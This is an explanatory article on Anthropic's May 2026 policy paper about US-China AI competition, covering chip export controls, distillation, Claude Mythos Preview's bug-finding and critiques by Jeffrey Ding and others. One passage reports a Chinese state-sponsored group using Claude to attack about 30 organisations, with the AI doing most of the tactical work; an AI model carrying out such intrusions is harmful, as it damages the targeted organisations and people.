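# Anthropic's May 2026 paper on AI competition between the United States and China

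## The paper, its publisher and its setting

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* is a policy paper on the competition in artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China. The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published it on 14 May 2026. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay well ahead of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in advanced AI, and it asks the US government for new measures to keep them ahead. The title refers to two imagined versions of 2028, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and another in which the two countries are nearly level.

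Anthropic calls the text "a new paper" and still lists it among the main documents on its *Policy* page. Readers have called it a "manifesto". One day after publication, Backer (2026), in *Science Fiction Double Feature*, placed it alongside a text by the data-analysis company Palantir that was already known by that label. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), called it a "policy paper", though it thought the release "inexplicably ill-timed". The newsletter ChinAI called the contents dogma. "Policy paper" describes the form better than "manifesto" because most of the text concerns the supply of chips, and it ends with requests to Congress and the Trump administration.

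### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and later on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that specialised chips provide, and AI companies now house hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres.

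Anthropic considers compute important because, all else equal, more computing power in training gives predictably better models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated this with invented figures in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to make training cheaper, so after a twofold improvement the 40% model would cost $5 million. Amodei argues that companies spend the whole saving on training a smarter model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. If so, more efficient training does not remove a country's need for chips.

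Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain foreign buyers or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has changed the limits several times. The H100, a leading chip from the American designer Nvidia, was off limits to China from its release. Nvidia could sell China the H800 until Washington banned it in October 2023, and could still sell a weaker chip, the H20, in January 2025. The chipmaking machines that are hardest to replace are those for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it cannot legally sell them to China.

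These rules govern the sale of goods, so they do not cover a Chinese company that rents time on the same chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre and uses them over the internet. This is called the "remote access" or "cloud access" gap.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The dispute between American and Chinese companies concerns unauthorised distillation, in which the stronger model's owner forbids it and the copier often uses disguised accounts.

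An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers have released many of their best models this way. Anthropic objects that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

### The week of publication

President Donald Trump landed in Beijing on 13 May 2026, the day before the paper appeared. An agency photograph carried by Channels Television (2026) shows Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the delegation. Huang had joined at the last minute, and his presence raised hopes for sales of the H200, a chip stronger than anything Nvidia could legally sell to China a year earlier. Trump had approved H200 shipments in January, but according to Semafor's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China*, Nvidia had not yet sold any there.

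The day Anthropic published, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 chip, so the loosening that Anthropic feared had already partly happened. Asia Times, citing Reuters, named Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, among the firms. The summit then ended with "no signs of a breakthrough" on the chip, according to Chronicle.lu's *Trump leaves Beijing with few wins but warm words for Xi*. By then the hold-up was largely on the Chinese side. The consultancy Sinolytics explained in *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* that Chinese buyers had paused their orders on guidance from Beijing. An analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, doubted that the sales would go through at all, since China's government was pushing domestic chips.

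For years both parties had agreed on keeping the best AI chips from China, but the Trump administration had "upended that consensus", according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Congress was moving the other way. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of bipartisan bills to tighten the controls. The White House and industry were both expected to object, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed in both the House and the Senate, would ban exports of the most capable AI chips to foreign adversaries. For other advanced chips, it would require the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a licence, according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*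 lists three companion bills, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, the last of which is aimed at the gap in controls on cloud access.

The Decoder called the timing "no coincidence" in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. This is an inference, since Anthropic does not mention the visit, but it is an easy one to make about a paper that asks lawmakers to act within the year. Lawmakers have been slow to act. In July, a news item republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) said three of the bills were heading into the Senate's annual defence bill. Semafor reported that they still faced opposition from the White House in August.

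### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Five weeks before the paper, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. The model was general-purpose, but its programming skill made it unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that it found thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to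 get from ordinary user access to full control of the machine.

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders these skills first. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage. In the announcement, Anthropic already drew the later paper's political conclusion that such capabilities were a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

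In the 2028 paper, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a "wake-up call", partly because it sees the model as a sign that AI progress is speeding up, which leaves governments less time. Its other reason is that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first use of a system for breaking into American infrastructure. To show how large the jump was, Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox web browser, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for 2025.

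The arithmetic is correct. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported 423 security fixes for April in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives a 2025 average of 21.5 a month, or about 258 for the year, so April's total was 19.7 times the monthly average.

Of the 423 bugs, Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla divides the remaining 111 roughly into thirds: more finds by Mythos Preview, finds by other AI models, and finds by older methods such as fuzzing (bombarding a program with random input). Mythos Preview therefore found about 308, or nearly three-quarters of the bugs. That total is still more than Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, but it is about 14 times the old monthly average, rather than the 20 times suggested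 by Anthropic's sentence.

Mozilla credits the change both to better models and to the software its engineers built around them, which has the models write and run a test to prove that each suspected bug is real. Mozilla first got this working with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and monthly fixes had already risen to 60 or 70 by February and March. More than 100 people then contributed code to the effort. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but it cautions that one such bug is usually not enough to break into Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. The episode is good evidence that AI had become very useful to people defending software, but it is harder to tell from it how much a hostile government would have gained from the same model.

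On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It did not say whether these included Chinese companies. By October, it was offering its newer Mythos models to qualifying security professionals through a standing programme, which took in the Glasswing members.

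### Anthropic's earlier statements on China

Amodei was arguing for tighter chip controls well before Mythos. In early January 2025 he made the case in a newspaper article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones on some tasks at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and many people concluded that the controls had failed.

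Amodei's essay on DeepSeek was a reply to that conclusion. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality had been falling roughly fourfold a year, so a cheap model that matched American work from seven to ten months earlier was about what he would have expected. DeepSeek also had plenty of chips, reportedly 50,000 worth around $1 billion. Some were bought before Washington banned them, some were still legal and some were probably smuggled. The real test of the controls would come in 2026 or 2027, he argued, when building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. If China could get them, the world would be "bipolar", with two powers holding such AI. If not, it would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the leader might make its lead last by using its AI to build better AI. He concluded that this made the controls "even more existentially important".

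Amodei was mild about DeepSeek, describing its staff as curious researchers rather than adversaries. He declined to take a position on whether the company had distilled American models, and he did not discuss open weights. A week later, in an interview with Schneider (2025) for *ChinaTalk*, he did discuss defences against distillation, and he made an early version of the argument that a neck-and-neck race is bad for safety.

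The outgoing Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted the world into three tiers: close allies, who could buy AI chips with few restrictions; most other countries, which faced some limits; and adversaries such as China, which faced strict ones. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of its submission of 30 April, Anthropic supported the rule and asked for it to be tightened in places. A buyer in the middle tier could order the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips, about $40 million worth, without a licence. Anthropic wanted to lower this threshold because smugglers could place many orders just below it. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and cited smugglers who had hidden processors in a false pregnancy bump and packed others alongside live lobsters. It proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips under agreements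 between governments. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned from an unsupported region, wherever it operated. Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services; it also mentioned distillation. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the step as the first of its kind by a major American AI firm and put the possible cost in the hundreds of millions.

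Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the CCP close the gap. He described a competition to build the best models, spread them around the world, and adopt them at home, above all in national security. He accused Chinese labs of using distillation to "freeload" on American research, and urged Congress to consider barring Chinese companies from frontier models across the industry. He also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. He warned against selling H200 chips to China, but Trump approved the sales the following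 month.

The fullest account of why Anthropic fears the CCP in particular is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay its chief executive published in January 2026 (Amodei, 2026). Amodei starts from what he calls "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at once. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse but such AI would not. He ranks the CCP first among those who might misuse powerful AI, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state, and he compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

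By the start of 2026, Anthropic had made most of the case in public. Chhabra had asked for as large a lead as possible, while the 2028 paper specifies a lead of 12 to 24 months and a year by which to have it. The paper also explains differently how Chinese labs keep up. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei had stressed the company's talent and played down smuggling, because he thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade in chips but hardly $10 billion. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic still praises the talent but says that Chinese labs stay close by evading export controls and distilling American models. It had formally accused three of the labs of distillation in February. Its examples of evasion include a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers. The paper also presents open-weight models, which the DeepSeek essay did not mention, as a danger.

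In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had put democratic governments second and AI companies fourth on his list of those who might abuse powerful AI, though he found it "somewhat awkward" to name the companies. He also wanted hard limits on what democracies may do with AI to their own citizens. The 2028 paper has no such list, and it describes repression only by authoritarian governments.

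## What Anthropic argues

The 2028 paper combines Anthropic's earlier points into one argument about timing. Anthropic argues that AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power is about two years away, that China cannot yet make enough chips to build it alone, and that the US government can still limit what China gets from American companies. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises.

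1. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and the balance of power, will probably exist by 2028. More compute keeps producing better models, and developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI.
2. The countries that build the most advanced AI first will shape the rules and norms for its use.
3. The CCP would use such AI to automate repression and strengthen its military, and China is the only country besides the United States with labs near the frontier.
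4. Compute decides who leads, and the democracies have far more of it.
5. Chinese labs have stayed close through two loopholes. They get American chips by smuggling them or by using data centres abroad, and they distil American models without permission.
6. Closing both loopholes now could give the democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would then tend to grow.

Anthropic concludes that, starting in 2026, the United States should tighten its chip controls, stop the copying of American AI models, and spread American AI abroad.

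Anthropic hedges several of these steps. It writes that a good outcome depends only "in part" on where the best systems come from, and that it "may be possible" to lock in the lead. The date has also changed since January 2025, when Amodei and Pottinger wrote in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that they expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027.

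Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips also makes it harder for Chinese labs to compensate by inventing more efficient methods, because researchers find such methods by running experiments, which need chips too. The side with more chips should therefore find more of these methods, and its advantage should compound once AI models do much of the research. To show the size of the gap, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

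The fear of automated repression comes from Amodei's January 2026 essay, and the 2028 paper adds a military argument. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects the army to field new capabilities "in weeks, not years". Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a country ahead in AI could also pull ahead in other technologies with military uses. Anthropic also argues that safety will suffer if the two countries are nearly level, because companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments will hesitate to regulate.

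Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It says only that American models are now "at least several months" ahead. Chhabra gave the closest thing to a derivation two months later, at a security conference in Aspen (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months on average and thought it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled American models. If that is right, ending distillation would bring the lead into the lower half of Anthropic's range, and chip controls would have to extend it further. This would take time because Chinese labs would keep what they have already learned by copying.

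### The four fronts

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or who makes the best use of AI in business and government at home
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the world economy runs on
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects model capabilities to cause the largest geopolitical changes, and because better models win more users at home and abroad. But China might still come out ahead overall with slightly weaker models if it put them to work sooner in its economy and security services and sold subsidised AI cheaply abroad. Anthropic sees Beijing's "AI+" programme for adopting AI across the economy as an attempt to do this. It sees the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which promotes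 exports of American AI, as a sign that Washington also understands the value of distribution.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage, though it also describes "a race for compute" and warns of a "neck-and-neck race". The paper's urgency is harder to reconcile with this view. Anthropic tells policymakers that this year's decisions "will determine the future of transformative AI", but in a contest without end, a country that was level with its rival in 2028 could still pull ahead later. The urgency makes more sense if there is something close to a finish line, such as the "runaway advantage" that Amodei feared in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which the leader uses its AI to build better AI and becomes very hard to catch.

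### The two scenarios

In one of Anthropic's two pictures of 2028, Washington has tightened the controls. In the other it has left them alone or loosened them.

| | Democracies well ahead | China nearly level |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in models | 12 to 24 months and growing; China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030 | A few months, with China approaching parity |
| Adoption at home | Transformative AI is at work in American finance, health care, life sciences and cybersecurity | China adopts slightly weaker models faster, in its economy and its armed forces |
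| Cyber power | Defenders fix weaknesses, and the CCP struggles to keep its footholds in their networks | Chinese military hackers get further into critical systems in the United States and most other countries |
| World market | American AI is the "backbone" of the world economy, and Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common around the world, especially in lower-cost markets, and offer cheaper models that are good enough |
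| Who sets the norms | A coalition led by democracies, with leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments, according to the paper's introduction |

In the favourable scenario, America's advantages reinforce one another. A large lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, its partners enlarge the market for American AI, and the best researchers go where the best models are. In the unfavourable scenario, China meets its own needs with American chips that it buys under licence, smuggles or uses remotely, which frees its older chips for export.

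The unfavourable scenario is milder than the introduction suggests. In the introduction, Anthropic describes Chinese companies catching up and "even overtaking America", while the best models automate repression. In the scenario, Chinese models are still "only a few months behind". The scenario does not discuss repression, and its only point about norms is that there would be Chinese influence over the markets that use Chinese data centres.

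The introduction is about Chinese AI firms overtaking American ones, but the 2028 scenario never shows that happening. In the scenario, faster adoption shifts the balance of power towards China. Amodei argued in his DeepSeek essay that, even at parity in AI, China could put more talent and money into military uses and, helped by its industrial base, take a commanding lead overall. China could therefore overtake the United States in power without overtaking it in models, but this would not match the introduction's focus on AI firms.

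Anthropic says that today's gap is also roughly a few months. The unfavourable scenario is therefore close to the present situation carried forward two years, to a time when models are far more powerful. Anthropic argues that a lead of a few months will no longer be enough by then. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026) said that the United States "keeps" its lead of 12 to 24 months in the favourable scenario, but Anthropic presents that lead as something still to be won.

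Several outcomes lie between the two scenarios. The lead could settle at about ten months. Washington could tighten the controls and see little change because Chinese labs had found other ways to improve. It could leave them loose and see the lead grow anyway, since American companies have much more money to invest, as Anthropic points out. China could trail by two years in models and still use AI more widely at home or sell more of it abroad. Anthropic raises that last possibility when it explains the four fronts, but in each scenario all the fronts it describes move in the same direction. Neither scenario includes a delay in transformative AI or an agreement between the two governments to limit it.

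In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding lists seven assumptions in the paper that he considers unfounded, including the claim that there are only two scenarios. He also doubts that the world will divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. For example, the American company Perplexity already offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

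The paper describes one scenario in which the measures worked and another in which nobody tried them, but none in which Washington tried them and they failed. This omission makes the recommendations look more effective than Anthropic has shown them to be. It does not make them wrong, and policy papers commonly contrast two scenarios.

### The three policy requests

Anthropic first asks Washington to close the loopholes in its hardware controls: smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and gaps in the rules on chipmaking machines. The company wants tighter rules and larger budgets for enforcement. Elsewhere in the paper, it mentions deep ultraviolet lithography, an older way of printing circuits that Chinese chipmakers depend on, and the servicing of the machines used for it.

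Anthropic next asks for measures against copying. Congress could make clear in law that unauthorised distillation is illegal. The government could punish the labs responsible and make it easier for American AI companies to share technical information and warnings with one another and with officials. The request's heading also mentions restricting access to models, but Anthropic does not say who should lose access or how. In December, Chhabra had called more specifically for an industry-wide bar on Chinese companies.

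Finally, Anthropic asks the Trump administration to keep promoting American chips and models abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese ones. It proposes no new measure for this. In January, Amodei mocked the use of a similar-sounding idea, that America "wins" by spreading its technology around the world, to justify selling chips to China. The two positions are compatible as long as the exports go elsewhere.

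Promoting American AI abroad can conflict with keeping the most capable models from adversaries, a problem the 2028 paper does not discuss. In June, Sherwood News reported, the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, later defended the brief restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...*. A foreign government choosing between American and Chinese AI might instead conclude that it could lose access to American models.

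The three requests cover the four fronts unevenly. Those on chips and copying are meant mainly to hold back Chinese models, and the one on exports is about global distribution. None would speed up adoption inside the United States, even though Anthropic calls for faster adoption in the introduction and warns that China could gain the advantage in adoption with weaker models.

Anthropic does not endorse any bill by name in the paper. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills were "a good first step".

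### Which premises the conclusion needs

The 2028 date mainly affects how urgent the argument is. If transformative AI came in 2032, the case for chip controls would still hold if China still could not make enough good chips of its own. Amodei came close to stating this condition in January 2026, when he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. The argument weakens the longer AI takes to arrive, because Chinese chipmakers have more time to catch up.

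Repression and military power are separate reasons to fear a Chinese lead, and either would be enough. Anthropic could also be wrong about how much Chinese labs gain from distillation without losing the case for chip controls, but its argument depends on being right about compute. If Chinese labs can keep pace with far fewer chips, tighter controls will not produce a long lead. The plan against distillation would also be weaker, since Anthropic expects a shortage of chips to make it harder for Chinese labs to distil effectively.

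The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a lead of 12 to 24 months is long enough. In the favourable scenario, China has models equivalent to America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. If those models can automate repression, the lead alone delays automated repression inside China by a year or two but does not prevent it. Amodei had already written that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China", and that several rival powers with equally strong AI could each repress their own people.

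Anthropic answers that the lead would keep growing and give Washington leverage over Beijing. It says little about how that leverage would work, or why the CCP would trade away a tool that secured its rule. The lead looks more useful against other dangers. For example, a year's head start in finding software flaws gives defenders a year to fix them. The lead might also matter a great deal in war, though Amodei's comparison in June involved a longer gap. He thought a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

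### What the paper sets aside

Anthropic says it is leaving the subject of resilience for another time, though it calls stability and good policymaking a "critical advantage". The paper does not discuss AI systems that escape human control or democratic governments that use AI against their own citizens.

Anthropic covers catastrophic risks and job disruption in separate policy frameworks. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. For workers, he suggested wage insurance, tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and income support if AI permanently reduced demand for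 labour.

Amodei also proposed protections for civil liberties. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing adverse government action a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. In January, he had already described domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as "bright red lines" that democracies should not cross.

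Leaving all this out weakens the paper's argument, though the omission is understandable in a paper written to win support for chip controls. Anthropic reasons that the arrival of transformative AI will go better if democracies are ahead. That follows only if American companies can control what they build and American law can restrain the government that uses it. Otherwise, a two-year lead might only mean that the danger appears in the United States first.

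The June essay comes closer to setting these conditions. Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, and less democratic countries could join if they met the same standards. The 2028 paper calls for democracies to lead but sets no such standards for them.

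### Who agrees

Outside Anthropic, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the fullest case for a larger lead. He was a civil servant for ten years, under both Trump and Biden, and worked on technology in the Biden White House when it introduced the chip controls of 2022. In Mallaby and McGuire's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), he recalls that officials judged the controls worth imposing whether or not more compute kept producing better AI, though he thought it a strong possibility that it would.

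In Froman and McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview published on 31 July, his main argument is that a larger lead over China would give Washington time to write good AI rules. While China is close behind, he says, American politicians will find it very hard to pass safety rules that could endanger their country's lead, and Chinese labs will cut corners because they believe they can catch up. He warns that without a larger lead, a president may have to choose between stopping AI systems from hacking companies and preserving American supremacy. This argument gives supporters of strict regulation a reason to want chip controls, but it depends on politicians using the extra time to regulate.

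McGuire is less hopeful than Anthropic about stopping distillation, and thinks the United States probably cannot stop it completely. But distillation replaces only part of the work of training a model, so he would deny Chinese labs the chips they need for the rest. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on detecting every disguised account. Froman and McGuire also discuss a measure that is not in the 2028 paper. McGuire would forbid American businesses to deal with Chinese AI companies, and American cloud providers to host their models.

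McGuire requires a longer lead than Anthropic does. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him on the podcast, suggested that a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly a country builds useful applications. McGuire largely accepted this, but he thought no advantage in applications could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. They left open whether one could make up for a lead of 12 to 18 months, the lower half of Anthropic's range.

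David Feith, who worked on technology at Trump's National Security Council, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) argues that AI allows a state to track and coerce people individually, on a scale that was impossible for twentieth-century tyrants. He also thinks that compute will probably decide the contest. He answers the objection that controls push China to make its own chips by pointing out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without any comparable American controls. These examples show that Beijing wants self-reliance in any case, but the controls may still make it try harder.

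Feith thinks it is wrong to judge the policy, as others do, by how many chips American companies sell in China. Those chips help Chinese firms train better models and build stronger cloud services, which then compete with American ones in other countries. He asked the senators to pass six bills, several of which closely match Anthropic's requests. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines with America's. The Chip Security Act would require chip companies to build smuggling detection into their products. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would identify foreign companies that distil American models and warn the models' owners.

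Anthropic's allies in government agree most readily about copying through distillation. Anthropic notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill on distillation and that the White House science office published a memo about it. Froman and McGuire report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the practice "IP theft" in July. But Feith had told the senators in June that the administration had taken no action to counter it.

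The administration is a less reliable ally on chips. It says China should not have the most advanced ones, but has approved sales of the H20 and H200. According to Feith, it also shelved a rule that would have extended American restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. He thinks the government accidentally opened another gap in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing Biden's diffusion rule without replacing it. For about a year, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers containing Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Commerce Department issued guidance against this on 31 May 2026, two weeks after Anthropic published its paper.

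## The view that AI power spreads slowly and no country wins outright

Jeffrey Ding replied to the 2028 paper in his newsletter, ChinAI, about two weeks after Anthropic published it. He mainly objects that Anthropic mistakes having the best AI for having power. Ding would put adoption first among Anthropic's four fronts, ahead of model intelligence.

The argument comes from Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. It concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. The gains arrive slowly because each industry has to work out its own uses, train people and rearrange its work. They go mainly to the country whose industries adopt the technology most widely, which may not be the one that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals,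 but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, and the country's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

Ding writes that he found long timelines of this kind for more than ten general-purpose technologies. If AI follows them, its main effect on national power will take ten years or more to appear, and a lead of months in 2028 will matter much less than Anthropic thinks. The long-run drawbacks of chip controls, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, would also matter more.

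### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the theory to military power in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their main case. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces broadly but late, and that it favours those backed by a strong civilian industry.

According to Ding, electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. The US Navy put electric lights on a warship, the *Trenton*, in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, but the ship still sailed and fought much as before. The navy did not commission a battleship with electric motors driving the propellers until 1918. It first needed better generators, trained electricians and an industry able to supply both. Ding thinks Anthropic's interest in drone swarms repeats an old mistake of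 focusing on eye-catching weapons.

The comparison has limits. Part of the delay with electricity was physical, since somebody had to build the power stations and lay the cables, whereas an army can copy a new AI model onto computers it already owns. The rest of the delay was in training and organisation, and armed forces are still slow at both. The US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025, an example from Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight barriers to military AI:

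- unsolved technical problems
- cultural inertia
- bureaucracy
- politics
- weak industrial capacity
- testing
- the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing units
- the need for human approval

### "Weeks, not years"

Anthropic expects governments to adopt AI quickly. It says a government could field some capabilities within weeks, such as autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating swarms.

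Ding followed up the citation and found a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons had shrunk to weeks. His description fits an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones, said the cycle had gone from years to "weeks, and at most several months". He was talking about unmanned systems in general, most of them cheap and steered by a human pilot. He was much more cautious about AI, saying that drones with AI still needed an operator to direct them and approve the target, and that what Russians called a "swarm" almost always had at least one operator for each drone.

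At the same event, the researcher Kateryna Bondar said that Ukrainian drones used AI mainly to overcome jamming, and that this had proved hard. Ukrainian manufacturers found it simpler to fly the drone on a fibre-optic cable up to 40 or 50 kilometres long. The Institute for the Study of War likewise reports that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic ones instead.

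AI has still made a large difference in Ukraine. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. But Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

"Weeks" fairly describes how fast a country at war can improve a weapon it already mass-produces. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russia doing this with an Iranian attack drone, testing changes in combat and keeping those that worked. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of fielding drones that failed, the soldier said they would stop using them. A country at peace has less reason to accept that risk. In 2023 the Pentagon set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems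 within two years, but by the deadline it had received only hundreds.

The best evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from its own model, Claude. Maven, the US military's targeting software, mostly used computer vision, an older kind of AI that recognises objects in images. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000. A new model can therefore make a big difference soon after an army starts using it, but the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017. Steckler points out that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran without achieving strategic success. This suggests "weeks" could be about right for upgrading software an army already relies on, but far too short for systems it has yet to build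 and learn to use.

Public evidence on China is limited. Anthropic's example is the use of DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. DroneXL (2026) reports that early in the year the People's Liberation Army showed one operator controlling 200 drones, which goes well beyond the "swarms" Bendett described. But we can't tell from a demonstration how many units have the system or whether it would work under jamming. Ding also doubts that China's army is unusually good at using civilian technology. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry.

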